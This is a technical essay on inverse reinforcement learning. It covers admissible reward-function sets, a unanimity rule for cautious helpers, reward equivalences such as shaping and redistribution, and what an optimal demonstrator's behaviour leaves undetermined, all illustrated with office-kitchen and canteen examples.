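# Whether More Evidence Narrows the Set of Admissible Reward Functions

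## Reward functions, admissible sets and the unanimity rule

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. A reward function represents these wants by giving a number to each step the agent takes, and the task is to find which reward functions would explain the agent's behaviour. Almost always, many explain it equally well, and some of this ambiguity remains with any amount of data. This matters to anyone who acts on another's behalf and wants to make only changes that do no harm under any reward function that still fits the behaviour.

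A man leaves his desk every afternoon at four, walks to the office kitchen and makes tea. He may want the tea, the walk, or a few minutes of talk with whoever else is waiting for the kettle. A new assistant wonders whether to help. She could bring the tea to his desk, which would be kind if he wants tea but a nuisance if he wants the walk. She could switch the kettle on shortly before four, a smaller favour that would leave him less time to wait and talk. Or she could do nothing. She will learn nothing new by watching him do the same thing for another month, since all three motives predict it.

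### Policies and what they earn

The usual model for such situations is the Markov decision process, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out in its standard form. The agent is always in one of finitely many states and picks one of finitely many actions. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Reward arrives at every step, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks it in the same proportion for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of an immediate one. The expected total reward of a policy is

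J(π; R) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t under the reward function R, and E averages over the starting state, the dynamics and the policy's own randomness. Sorting all policies by J gives the policy ordering of R.

This sum runs over time. It is often easier to run it over state-action pairs, and for that one needs to know how much use a policy makes of each pair. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define the discounted frequency of a pair as

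d(s, a; π) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

Early visits weigh more than late ones, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies of all pairs add up to one. Now each use of the pair (s, a) at step t contributes γᵗR(s, a) to the total. Collect these contributions pair by pair, and the result is

J(π; R) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s, a; π) · R(s, a),

with the sum over all pairs. (Where the reward also depends on the next state, R(s, a) stands for its average over the possible next states.)

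A two-state example confirms the formula. Suppose the man starts at his desk and moves between the desk and the kitchen at every step, with γ = 0.9. He leaves the desk at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so that state-action pair has a frequency of 0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 0.526. Leaving the kitchen has the remaining 0.474. If he earns 1 each time he leaves the kitchen and nothing otherwise, J is 0.474/0.1 = 4.74, which matches the discounted sum of his rewards, 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + ….

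So J is linear in the frequencies. Changing the policy moves frequency from some pairs to others, and a reward function ranks the new policy higher exactly when the frequency moves, on balance, to pairs with higher rewards. Some tables of frequencies are impossible, because each state's total frequency has to match what the starting distribution and the dynamics deliver to it. These balance conditions are linear too, so the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and finding the best policy for a known R is a linear programme.

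For a fixed policy, J is also linear in R. If π scores at least as high as π₀ under each of two reward functions, it also does so under any mixture of them with non-negative weights.

### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from R and looks for a policy with a high J. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit him with observing at the time that it has no unique answer, even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They called the problem of this set being large "degeneracy", and proposed the heuristic of choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones.

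Econometricians had meanwhile arrived separately at much the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Kang (2026) lists applications from both traditions in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*: workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, physicians weighing risks against benefits, and pilots flying helicopters. In all of them, the data contain states, actions and next states, but no rewards.

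Choosing a single reward function can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Skalse and colleagues explain that if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use, it does not matter which one the algorithm returns. But the assistant in the office cannot be sure of this, because the motive she discards may be the real one, and it may be the one that counts against her plan.

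The cautious alternative is to keep the whole set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, trace this approach to a 2021 paper by Metelli and co-authors. The admissible set, here K, contains every reward function consistent with the evidence and with the assumed behavioural model, meaning the assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. For a demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour serves as evidence) who acts optimally with policy π_E, it is

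K = { R : J(π_E; R) = max over π of J(π; R) },

and papers on optimal demonstrators call this the feasible set. If the demonstrator may fall short of the best by some amount up to ε, the equation relaxes to an inequality and the set grows. If the demonstrator chooses noisily, by a rule that favours better actions without always taking the best, the set is different again. Lazzati and colleagues stress that the same observed policy leads to different answers under different assumptions of this kind. Nobody reads an admissible set off behaviour alone.

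Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that takes in a reward function and returns the data it would generate. An observer with unlimited data learns f(R*) exactly, where R* is the true reward function, but learns nothing beyond it, so every R with f(R) = f(R*) stays in the set. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that unlimited data narrow an unknown to a set rather than a single value. More data of the same kind help the observer estimate f(R*), but she needs another kind of evidence to separate two reward functions on which f agrees. Even then, she must assume that the demonstrator has a settled reward function to find.

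### The rule

A helper with an admissible set in hand still needs a rule for acting on it. Let π₀ be the status quo policy, the one that stays in force when no change qualifies. The unanimity rule permits a move from π₀ to π only if

1. J(π; R) ≥ J(π₀; R) for every R in K, and
2. J(π; R) > J(π₀; R) for at least one R in K.

Everyone on the list must at least not object, so to speak, and someone must gain.

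The idea has precedents in economics. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, replaced the assumption that a person can rank any two options with an inertia assumption, under which she leaves the status quo only for an alternative she prefers. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give such a person a set of possible beliefs and a set of possible utility functions. She leaves the status quo only if the alternative is strictly better under every pairing of a belief with a utility function.

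Requiring a change to be strictly better under every member of K is stricter than the unanimity rule, and with reward functions it would prevent the helper from ever acting. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward function, which gives the same reward whatever happens, makes every policy optimal. It therefore fits any behaviour of an optimal agent in any environment, and no sequence of experiments can rule it out. Since it ranks all policies equally, no change is ever strictly better under it. Karni and Vierø avoid this problem in their investment model because they admit only utility functions that rise with money, which excludes constant functions.

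Excluding the constant reward function by assumption would not help much, because other reward functions can assign the same value to two particular policies and very different values to the rest. For example, a reward function that depends only on whether a man gets his walk assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in who switches on the kettle.

The second condition stops an agent from switching back and forth indefinitely between two policies that every admissible reward function ranks equal. With K fixed, no sequence of permitted moves can return to its starting point, because each move raises at least one J and lowers none.

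The unanimity rule depends only on how each reward function ranks a change against the status quo, not on the size of the difference. A reward function that scores the change slightly below the status quo blocks it, just as one that scores it far below does. Two reward functions that rank policies in the same order therefore always block the same changes.

Here is each arrangement's value per afternoon under each of the man's three possible motives. Because all afternoons are alike, J is the value shown divided by 1 − γ, so the arrangements rank the same by J as by the values shown.

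| Motive | Stays at desk, no tea | Makes tea himself (status quo) | Kettle switched on early | Tea brought to desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Walk | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Company | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

On his own, the man chooses between the first two arrangements, and each motive explains his choice. Both of the assistant's ideas fail. Bringing him tea would be worse if his motive is the walk or the company, and putting the kettle on early would be worse if it is the company, so she leaves things as they are.

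### What more evidence can do

Evidence constrains which reward functions are admissible. Amin and Singh restate a theorem of Ng and Russell that an observed policy is optimal under R exactly when no single departure from it, in any state, would increase the expected return. Each possible departure gives one linear inequality in R. A second experiment adds its own inequalities, and the reward functions consistent with both experiments form the intersection of the sets consistent with each. The same holds for the imperfect demonstrators of Kim and colleagues, each of whom has a stated bound on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal.

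K is an intersection, so with exact constraints a new demonstrator can only shrink it or leave it the same. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition for it to shrink. The bound on the new demonstrator's shortfall must be smaller than the share of their discounted frequency that falls on previously unvisited pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited ten pairs and the new one has a fifth of their discounted frequency on other pairs, a bound below 0.02 is enough, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to one.

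All this assumes that the constraints are true. Estimates from a finite sample can be wrong, and a revised estimate may readmit a reward function that an earlier one excluded. A false constraint is worse. If an observer overstates a demonstrator's competence, the intersection may exclude the true reward function, and the set then keeps shrinking around wrong ones. An empty set would be a sign of the mistake, but K never becomes empty because the constant reward function satisfies every constraint of this sort.

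Under the unanimity rule, a smaller K means fewer possible objections, so any change that met the first condition before still meets it, and others may now meet it too. Karni and Vierø prove the corresponding result for their investor, whose inertia they measure by the range of prices at which she keeps her portfolio. For example, suppose she holds equal amounts of two securities, each of which pays a dollar in one of two states of the world. If her probability for the first state lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, she keeps her portfolio at every relative price between 0.67 and 1.5. If her beliefs narrow to between 0.45 and 0.55, the price range narrows to between 0.82 and 1.22.

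The growth in permitted changes has one exception. The second condition requires at least one reward function in the set to rank the new policy strictly higher, and new evidence may remove the only one that does. The change is then no longer permitted, but nothing is lost, since every remaining reward function ranks the two policies equal.

The office kitchen example shows that a shrinking set, a set that shrinks to a single reward function, and a helper who is free to act are separate conditions rather than three stages of one process. Assume that the interruption gives the man a reward of −1 if he leaves his desk and does not find what he came for.

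- One week all his colleagues are away, and he goes down at four as usual. Company alone cannot explain this. Tea and the walk remain, and the assistant may now switch on the kettle, which is better for a man who wants tea and indifferent to one who wants the walk.
- Suppose instead that the kitchen is shut for repairs, and he stays at his desk although the corridor is open. That excludes the walk. Tea and company remain, company still counts against both of her ideas, and she has gained nothing.
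- Or the kitchen is shut and he walks down the corridor all the same. Now only the walk is left. She knows his motive exactly, and there is still nothing for her to do: early boiling makes no difference to him, and tea at his desk would spoil his afternoon.

Real admissible sets are harder to narrow than a list of three because they also contain mixtures. One mixture gives tea a weight of 0.4 and company 0.6. A man with this reward function goes down to an empty kitchen, since the trip is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, but he is worse off with the early kettle, at 2.8 against 3. The mixture therefore remains admissible after the week without colleagues, and the unanimity rule still prevents the change. The assistant would need evidence against every mixture in which company outweighs tea.

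More evidence cannot narrow the set to a single reward function. Amin and Singh show that doubling all rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the optimal behaviour in any environment, so these variants remain in the set along with the true reward function. This does not harm the helper, because the variants rank policies in the same order as the true reward function.

The demonstrator's competence can restrict the assistant more than ambiguity about his reward function does. Suppose he acts optimally, his own policy is the status quo, and the assistant can choose only among policies that were already open to him. K contains only reward functions under which his policy is optimal, so they all rank it at least as high as any available alternative. Since no change is a strict improvement under any of them, the unanimity rule forbids every change, however small K becomes.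 The assistant can help only if she offers an option he did not have, the status quo differs from his own best policy, or he makes mistakes.

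## When two reward functions count as the same

Reward functions that rank all policies in the same order block the same changes, so the assistant needs to check only one of them. A long list of possible motives may therefore reduce to a much shorter one. This assumes a fixed environment, because reward functions that produce the same ranking can produce different ones if the transition dynamics or the discount factor changes.

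Two reward functions count as the same when they rank all policies in the same order. Agreeing on the best policy is not enough, because the assistant compares a proposal with the status quo, and neither has to be the best policy available.

### Scaling and shaping

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If a man values his walk at 2 and his tea at 3, then 200 and 300 describe the same preferences in smaller units. Every policy's J is multiplied by 100, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

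Potential shaping is less obvious, and it became well known through a practical problem. Engineers often give a learning agent extra rewards to guide it, but a badly chosen bonus can change what the agent learns to do. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The rider went round in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, near its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, gives a simple numerical example. An agent moves along a row of positions, receiving −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent can gain 1 each time it repeats the pair, for ever.

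The remedy is to give each position a potential, here 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, and to make the rider's bonus for each step equal to the change in potential. A forward step still has a reward of 2, but a backward step now has a reward of −4, so a round trip totals −2, as it did without any bonus.

With discounting, potential shaping by a function Φ that assigns a number to each state takes the form

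R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To see what it does to all the other policies, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so do γ²Φ(s₂) and all the later ones. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Since there are finitely many states, Φ cannot grow without limit, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. Every path from s₀ loses exactly Φ(s₀), wherever it goes afterwards. Averaging over the starting state gives

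J(π; R₂) = J(π; R₁) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The last term does not depend on π, because the agent does not choose where it starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's J by the same amount, so the gap between any proposal and the status quo does not change.

The man who walks back and forth between desk and kitchen, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 each time he leaves the kitchen, had a J of 4.74. If the kitchen is given a potential of 10 and the desk a potential of 0, going to the kitchen earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and leaving it earns 1 − 10 = −9. His discounted rewards then sum to 9 − 8.1 + 7.29 − … = 9/1.9, which is again 4.74 because he starts at the desk, where the potential is 0. Under the first reward function he seems to like leaving the kitchen, and under the second he seems to like arriving and dislike leaving, yet both functions rank all policies in the same order.

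Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Φ can also be the best total reward obtainable from each state. The notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) point out that the best obtainable total then becomes zero everywhere. Under the new reward function, an optimal agent receives zero reward on average at each step, and a mistake immediately loses the agent what it would otherwise have lost later. A reward function that rewards reaching a distant goal can therefore be equivalent to one that penalizes each mistake immediately.

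The same notes trace the result to Porteus, who had a similar one in 1975. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward changes the optimal policy in some environment. In a single given environment, though, other kinds of added reward can also leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### Moving reward between outcomes

Suppose that when the man walks to the kitchen, he finds a colleague there one time in four. Here are three reward functions for the trip.

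| | Colleague there (1 in 4) | Kitchen empty (3 in 4) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes company | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not mind | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers to be alone | −2 | 2 | 1 |

The man decides how often to go, but not whom he meets. Only the expected reward of going enters J, so all three reward functions give every policy the same J. Skalse and colleagues introduced this transformation, here called successor redistribution, under the name S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. It also permits any change to the reward for a next state that never occurs. Earlier analyses often let the reward depend only on the state and the action, so it could not be redistributed between next states.

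This equivalence is useful to the assistant because she does not need to know whether the man likes company, as long as her plans leave the chance of meeting someone at one in four. It no longer holds if she plans to invite a colleague along, since that changes the chance, and she then needs to know his preference.

### The policy-ordering theorem

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions produce the same policy ordering in a given environment exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution turns one into the other. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state. Under these conditions, two reward functions that produce the same ordering for one starting distribution do so for all of them.

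Half of the proof is already done. Scaling multiplies J by a positive number a, shaping adds a constant b, and redistribution leaves J unchanged. Together they give J₂ = aJ₁ + b, which preserves the order.

For the other half, suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, order all policies alike. Each J is a linear function on the polytope of achievable frequencies, and two linear functions can order its points in the same way only if J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some positive a. Scaling R₁ by a and shaping it with a potential of −b in the starting states and 0 elsewhere gives a reward function with the same J as R₂ for every policy. Skalse and Abate then show, by counting dimensions, that reward functions with identical J differ only by redistribution and by shaping whose potential averages zero over the starting states. These changes form a space of the same dimension as the set of all reward functions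 with a given J, so no other changes are possible.

Counting dimensions also shows how much of a reward function is irrelevant to the ordering. With n states and m actions, a reward function is a list of n²m numbers. Redistribution accounts for nm(n − 1) dimensions and shaping for n, which leaves n(m − 1). With two states, a desk and a kitchen, and two actions, staying and going, 6 of the 8 dimensions have no effect on the ordering. The other 2 form a plane, and since scaling removes length, only a direction in that plane remains, which a single angle specifies. With ten states and four actions, 30 of 400 dimensions remain.

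Skalse and Abate cite an earlier theorem by Skalse and others showing that if two reward functions order policies differently, they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, unless one of them ranks all policies equal, as a constant reward function does. Each additional ordering in the admissible set is therefore a possible reason to object to some change of policy. The objection may never arise in practice, because the disputed pair need not include the status quo.

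### What another experiment could reveal

Amin and Singh distinguish harmless from harmful ambiguity differently. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. Rewards in their setting depend only on the state. The reward functions (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first into the second. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, which they call representational. They also treat the constant reward function as a case of it.

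Experimental ambiguity is ambiguity that a further experiment might remove. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is rewarding too, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. The agent's behavior in the first maze fits both explanations. Moving the walls can show that y has some value to the agent, and another arrangement shows that the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent can stay on either square and collect the reward at every step, then the delay of 7 extra steps must outweigh x's larger reward. With a discount factor of 0.8, which Amin and Singh use in their simulations, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of x.

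This distinction concerns what an observer can find out, while the policy-ordering theorem concerns what a helper needs to know, and the two do not coincide:

| Difference between two reward functions | Could another environment reveal it? | Can it change a verdict in the present one? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling, or a constant added to every reward | No | No |
| Other potential shaping | Yes, with a different discount factor | No |
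| Successor redistribution | Yes, with different odds | No |
| A reward at y, or none | Yes | Yes |

Some experimental ambiguity is therefore not worth running an experiment to resolve. An observer who wants to understand the man would like to know whether he enjoys company, but an assistant doesn't need to know if her plans don't change the odds.

### Measuring the difference

Reward functions that are not equivalent may still be close, but Euclidean distance is a poor measure of this. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it a long way without changing the ordering, while flipping the sign of one that is almost zero barely moves it but reverses every preference. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances that first remove the differences that do not affect the ordering. Skalse and Abate use one of these distances as their standard, and computing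 it takes three steps.

1. Canonicalise. Among all the reward functions that shaping and redistribution can make from R, take the shortest, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards.
2. Normalise. Divide it by its length, so that scaling no longer matters. If the length is zero, leave it alone.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

Two standardised reward functions can be drawn as arrows of length 1 from the same point. If the angle between them is φ, the squared distance between their tips is 2 − 2 cos φ = 4 sin²(φ/2), so half the distance is sin(φ/2). A value of 0 means the two functions give the same ordering, 0.5 means the angle is 60 degrees, and 1 means they give opposite orderings.

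In the office kitchen example, each afternoon can be treated as one state, with the four arrangements as the actions: no tea, tea he makes himself, the kettle switched on early, and tea brought to his desk. With a single state, shaping can only add the same constant to every action's reward, so canonicalising amounts to subtracting the average.

| Motive | Values | After canonicalising | Length |
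|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0, 3, 4, 5 | −3, 0, 1, 2 | 3.74 |
| Walk | 0, 2, 2, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 2.00 |
| Company | 0, 3, 2, 0 | −1.25, 1.75, 0.75, −1.25 | 2.60 |

Dividing by the lengths gives an angle of about 16 degrees between walk and company, which corresponds to a distance of 0.14. Tea is 0.61 from walk and 0.63 from company.

The "walk" and "company" reward functions are therefore only a small distance apart, but only "company" penalizes the early kettle. Two reward functions can evaluate the same action differently at any distance above zero.

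What a small distance does limit is the damage. Suppose R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, and someone moves from π₁ to π₂ on that advice when the true reward function is R₁. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that

J(π₁; R₁) − J(π₂; R₁) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R₁, R₂),

where the maximum and minimum run over all policies under R₁, and U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound: some pair of policies always produces a loss of at least a fixed multiple of the distance. In the office, an assistant who goes by the walk when the man really wants company can cost him at most 1 out of a range of 3, by switching on the kettle. If she goes by the tea instead, she may bring it to his desk and cost him all 3.

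Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also tested how well such distances correlate with the loss from optimising the wrong reward function, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. One of their distances had a correlation of 0.856. Two older distances, EPIC and DARD, which ignore differences due to shaping but not those due to redistribution, reached 0.778 and 0.782.

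Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2, although the true distance is 0. This is probably because the method counts all noise as distance. The estimates still put the five reward functions tested in the expected order. That is good enough for choosing the closest candidate, but it would not assure a cautious helper that two reward functions always lead to the same verdict.

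For the unanimity rule, then, the number of reward functions in the admissible set matters much less than the number of different orderings they produce. Multiplying the tea motive by positive numbers and adding constants gives an infinite set of reward functions, but they all share one ordering, so the assistant may bring the man his tea. If the set instead contains just two reward functions, one for tea and one for company, the rule forbids both of her ideas.

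## What an optimal agent's behaviour leaves open

If an agent always acts optimally, an observer has reason to exclude every reward function under which the agent should have acted differently. This is simplest to analyse when the observer knows the agent's entire policy and makes no estimation errors. Ng and Russell solved this case in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state.

### The condition for optimality

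List the rewards of the n states in a column R. As Amin and Singh restate the theorem, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every row. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- P_π is a table of transition probabilities under π, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. I is the identity matrix.
- (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so each of its rows counts the discounted visits to every state from one starting state.
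- Multiplying those counts by R gives V, the total reward the agent can expect from each starting state under π.
- P_a is the table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. P_πV is therefore the expected value of the next state if the agent keeps to its policy, and P_aV is the expected value if it takes a once and then returns to its policy.

The condition is that no one-off departure from the agent's policy leads to a better next state. The present state's reward is the same either way, so it does not affect the comparison.

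Suppose a man can be at his desk or in the kitchen, with discount factor γ = 0.9, and his policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there. Let r_D and r_K be the rewards at the desk and in the kitchen. If he starts at the desk, he makes 1 discounted visit to the desk and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 to the kitchen, so V is r_D + 9r_K. If he starts in the kitchen, he makes 10 discounted visits there, so V is 10r_K. Departing from the policy in either room would take him to the desk next instead of the kitchen. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when 10r_K ≥ r_D + 9r_K, so we can infer from his behaviour only that r_K ≥ r_D.

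A man who walks back and forth between the rooms forever is harder to explain. At the desk, the condition requires the kitchen to have at least as high a V as the desk, and in the kitchen it requires the reverse. Both hold only if r_D = r_K, so if rewards depend only on the room, the reward function must be constant. If rewards can also depend on actions, a reward for walking could explain his behaviour too.

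For rewards of this more general kind, the condition uses the advantage of an action, which is what the agent would gain by taking it once and then returning to its policy:

adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

A policy is optimal in every state exactly when none of its advantages is positive.

### A cone with the constant reward function in it

Each of these inequalities has zero on one side. If R satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of R, and so does the sum of any two reward functions that satisfy them. The reward functions that satisfy them therefore form a convex cone. The cone always contains the constant reward functions, which make both sides zero because the probabilities in each row of P_π and P_a add up to one. Amin and Singh also put a minimum and a maximum on the rewards, which cuts the cone down to a polytope.

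Metelli and co-authors found an explicit recipe for the members of the cone in 2021, which Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, restate. A reward function is admissible exactly when

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − L(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state, and the loss L(s, a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for the others. The first two terms are potential shaping with potential −V, which does not affect the policy ordering. The loss is the advantage with its sign reversed.

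*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this description to demonstrators who act under limits. Each limit the demonstrator reaches adds another direction to the cone. For example, if a man always spends his whole budget, an observer cannot tell from his behaviour whether he would like to spend slightly more or much more.

With ten states and four actions, R(s, a) consists of 40 numbers. If the demonstrator takes one action in each state, the recipe replaces these with 10 values of V and 30 losses, and only the losses affect the ordering. Without evidence, each loss could be positive or negative, which gives about a billion combinations of signs. The demonstrator's behaviour excludes all but one of these combinations, but it does not restrict the sizes of the losses, so any departure could be a thousand times worse than any other.

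### Three dishes

A canteen serves the same three dishes, A, B and C, every day, and a man always takes A. This is a problem with one state and three actions. His behaviour gives two inequalities, R(A) ≥ R(B) and R(A) ≥ R(C), and neither compares B with C. The rewards for A, B and C could be 5, 4 and 0, if he likes B almost as much as A and can't stand C, or 5, 0 and 4, if his feelings about B and C are swapped. Observing him for a year instead of a week doesn't show which is right, because each lunch gives the same two inequalities.

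Standardised reward functions for three dishes differ only by an angle, and before the man has chosen anything, all 360 degrees are possible. Once we know that he always takes A, a range of 120 degrees remains. At one end of it, A and B are equally good and C is worse, and at the other, A and C are equally good and B is worse. These two extremes are 0.87 apart on the distance scale from 0 to 1.

A man who alternates between A and B and never takes C reveals more. If the observer may assume that he sometimes takes each of the dishes he likes best, then he likes A and B equally and C less, which settles the whole ordering. Skalse and Abate mention this case as one of the few exceptions to a general result. In every environment except those with one state and two actions, some reward functions share the same optimal actions but order policies differently. With one state and two actions, the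 set of optimal actions fixes the ordering.

They also describe exactly what the optimal actions do fix. Two reward functions have the same optimal policies if and only if an optimality-preserving transformation turns one into the other. To make such a transformation, choose any new value ψ(s) for each state. Then set the new rewards R₂ so that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for the rest. The old optimal actions earn exactly ψ, and all the others fall short of it by whatever amount one likes.

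Even this agreement on the best policies depends on seeing all the optimal actions. Skalse and Abate prove that a demonstrator who shows only some of them does not reveal the full set of optimal policies. A man who always chooses A out of habit, though he likes B just as much, looks the same as one who prefers A.

### Picking one reward function

Most algorithms return a single reward function from the admissible set, so they need a further criterion for choosing it. The Gradient's 2018 introduction, *Learning from humans*, describes two that Ng and Russell proposed. The first maximises the gap between the best action and the next best, within a bound on the rewards. The second favours small rewards by subtracting a penalty of λ times the sum of their absolute values.

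Applied to the canteen, with rewards between −1 and 1, the two criteria together give a different answer for each range of λ:

| Penalty λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The man's behaviour is the same in every row. With a high enough penalty, the algorithm returns the constant reward function, which the criteria were supposed to avoid. B and C are equally good in every row, although his behaviour has never shown that he values them equally. Suppose a colleague who fetches his lunch has been bringing him C. If she relied on any of these three reward functions, she would see no harm in switching to B, where the queue is shorter, even though he may detest B.

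Bayesian methods assign each reward function a prior probability and update it on the observed behaviour. But two reward functions that both make A the only best dish predict the same lunches, so their relative odds stay where the prior put them, however many lunches the observer sees. Evidence of a new kind can contradict a reward function that has already been selected. In an example from Amin and Singh, the constraints from a second experiment exclude the point that a selection rule had picked after the first.

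### Why unanimity becomes imitation

A helper who keeps the whole set avoids these arbitrary choices, but with an optimal demonstrator the unanimity rule allows her very little.

Let V(s) be what the demonstrator would earn from state s, and shape R with it. The reward for each pair becomes R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), which is the advantage. Shaping lowers every policy's J by the average of V over the starting states, which here is the demonstrator's own J. Writing J as a sum over discounted frequencies then gives, for any policy π,

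J(π; R) = J(π_E; R) + 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s, a; π) · adv(s, a).

A policy earns what the demonstrator earns, less a charge each time it does something he would not do. Suppose he takes one action in each state, and call every other action a departure. The difference between a proposal π and the status quo π₀ is then

J(π; R) − J(π₀; R) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ [d(s, a; π₀) − d(s, a; π)] · L(s, a),

with the sum over departures only.

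The losses can be any non-negative numbers, so for each departure there is an admissible reward function that assigns a loss of 1 to that departure and 0 to everything else. If a proposal makes some departure more frequent, it ranks lower under that departure's reward function, and the rule blocks it. If no departure becomes more frequent, every term in the sum is zero or positive, so no admissible reward function ranks the proposal lower. The rule therefore permits a change exactly when it makes no departure more frequent and at least one less frequent.

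Here is how this works out for a colleague who brings the man his lunch, in percentages of days.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 20 | 40 | 40 | |
| Always A | 100 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A replaces B | 60 | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| A replaces most of B, C the rest | 59 | 0 | 41 | No |
| B replaces C | 20 | 80 | 0 | No |

The arrangement with 59 percent A would give him the dish he always chooses on almost three times as many days. But it would also add one day of C in every hundred, which is enough to rule it out, because he might mind C and not mind B.

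When there are several states, correcting one mistake can make another more frequent. An experienced hospital porter always fetches the trolley from the storeroom and locks the door behind him. A trainee usually forgets the trolley, and when he does fetch it he leaves the door open. Reminding him only about the trolley would make him leave the door open more often, so a reward function that depends only on the door rules out that reminder. The rule permits reminding him about both at once.

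If the helper's status quo departs at all from the demonstrator's policy, the rule permits her to switch entirely to his policy, because doing so reduces every departure to zero. Once she has switched, the rule permits no further change, so she can at most equal him.

She could have done this by copying him, without inferring any rewards. Under the unanimity rule, inferring them gives her no added benefit in the environment where she watched him, despite Ng and Russell's argument, quoted in The Gradient, that rewards are the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Novel Variational Lower Bound for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts a related result from 2016, in which Ho and Ermon showed that inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of matching the demonstrator's discounted frequencies, meaning that a solution to one problem supplies a solution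 to the other.

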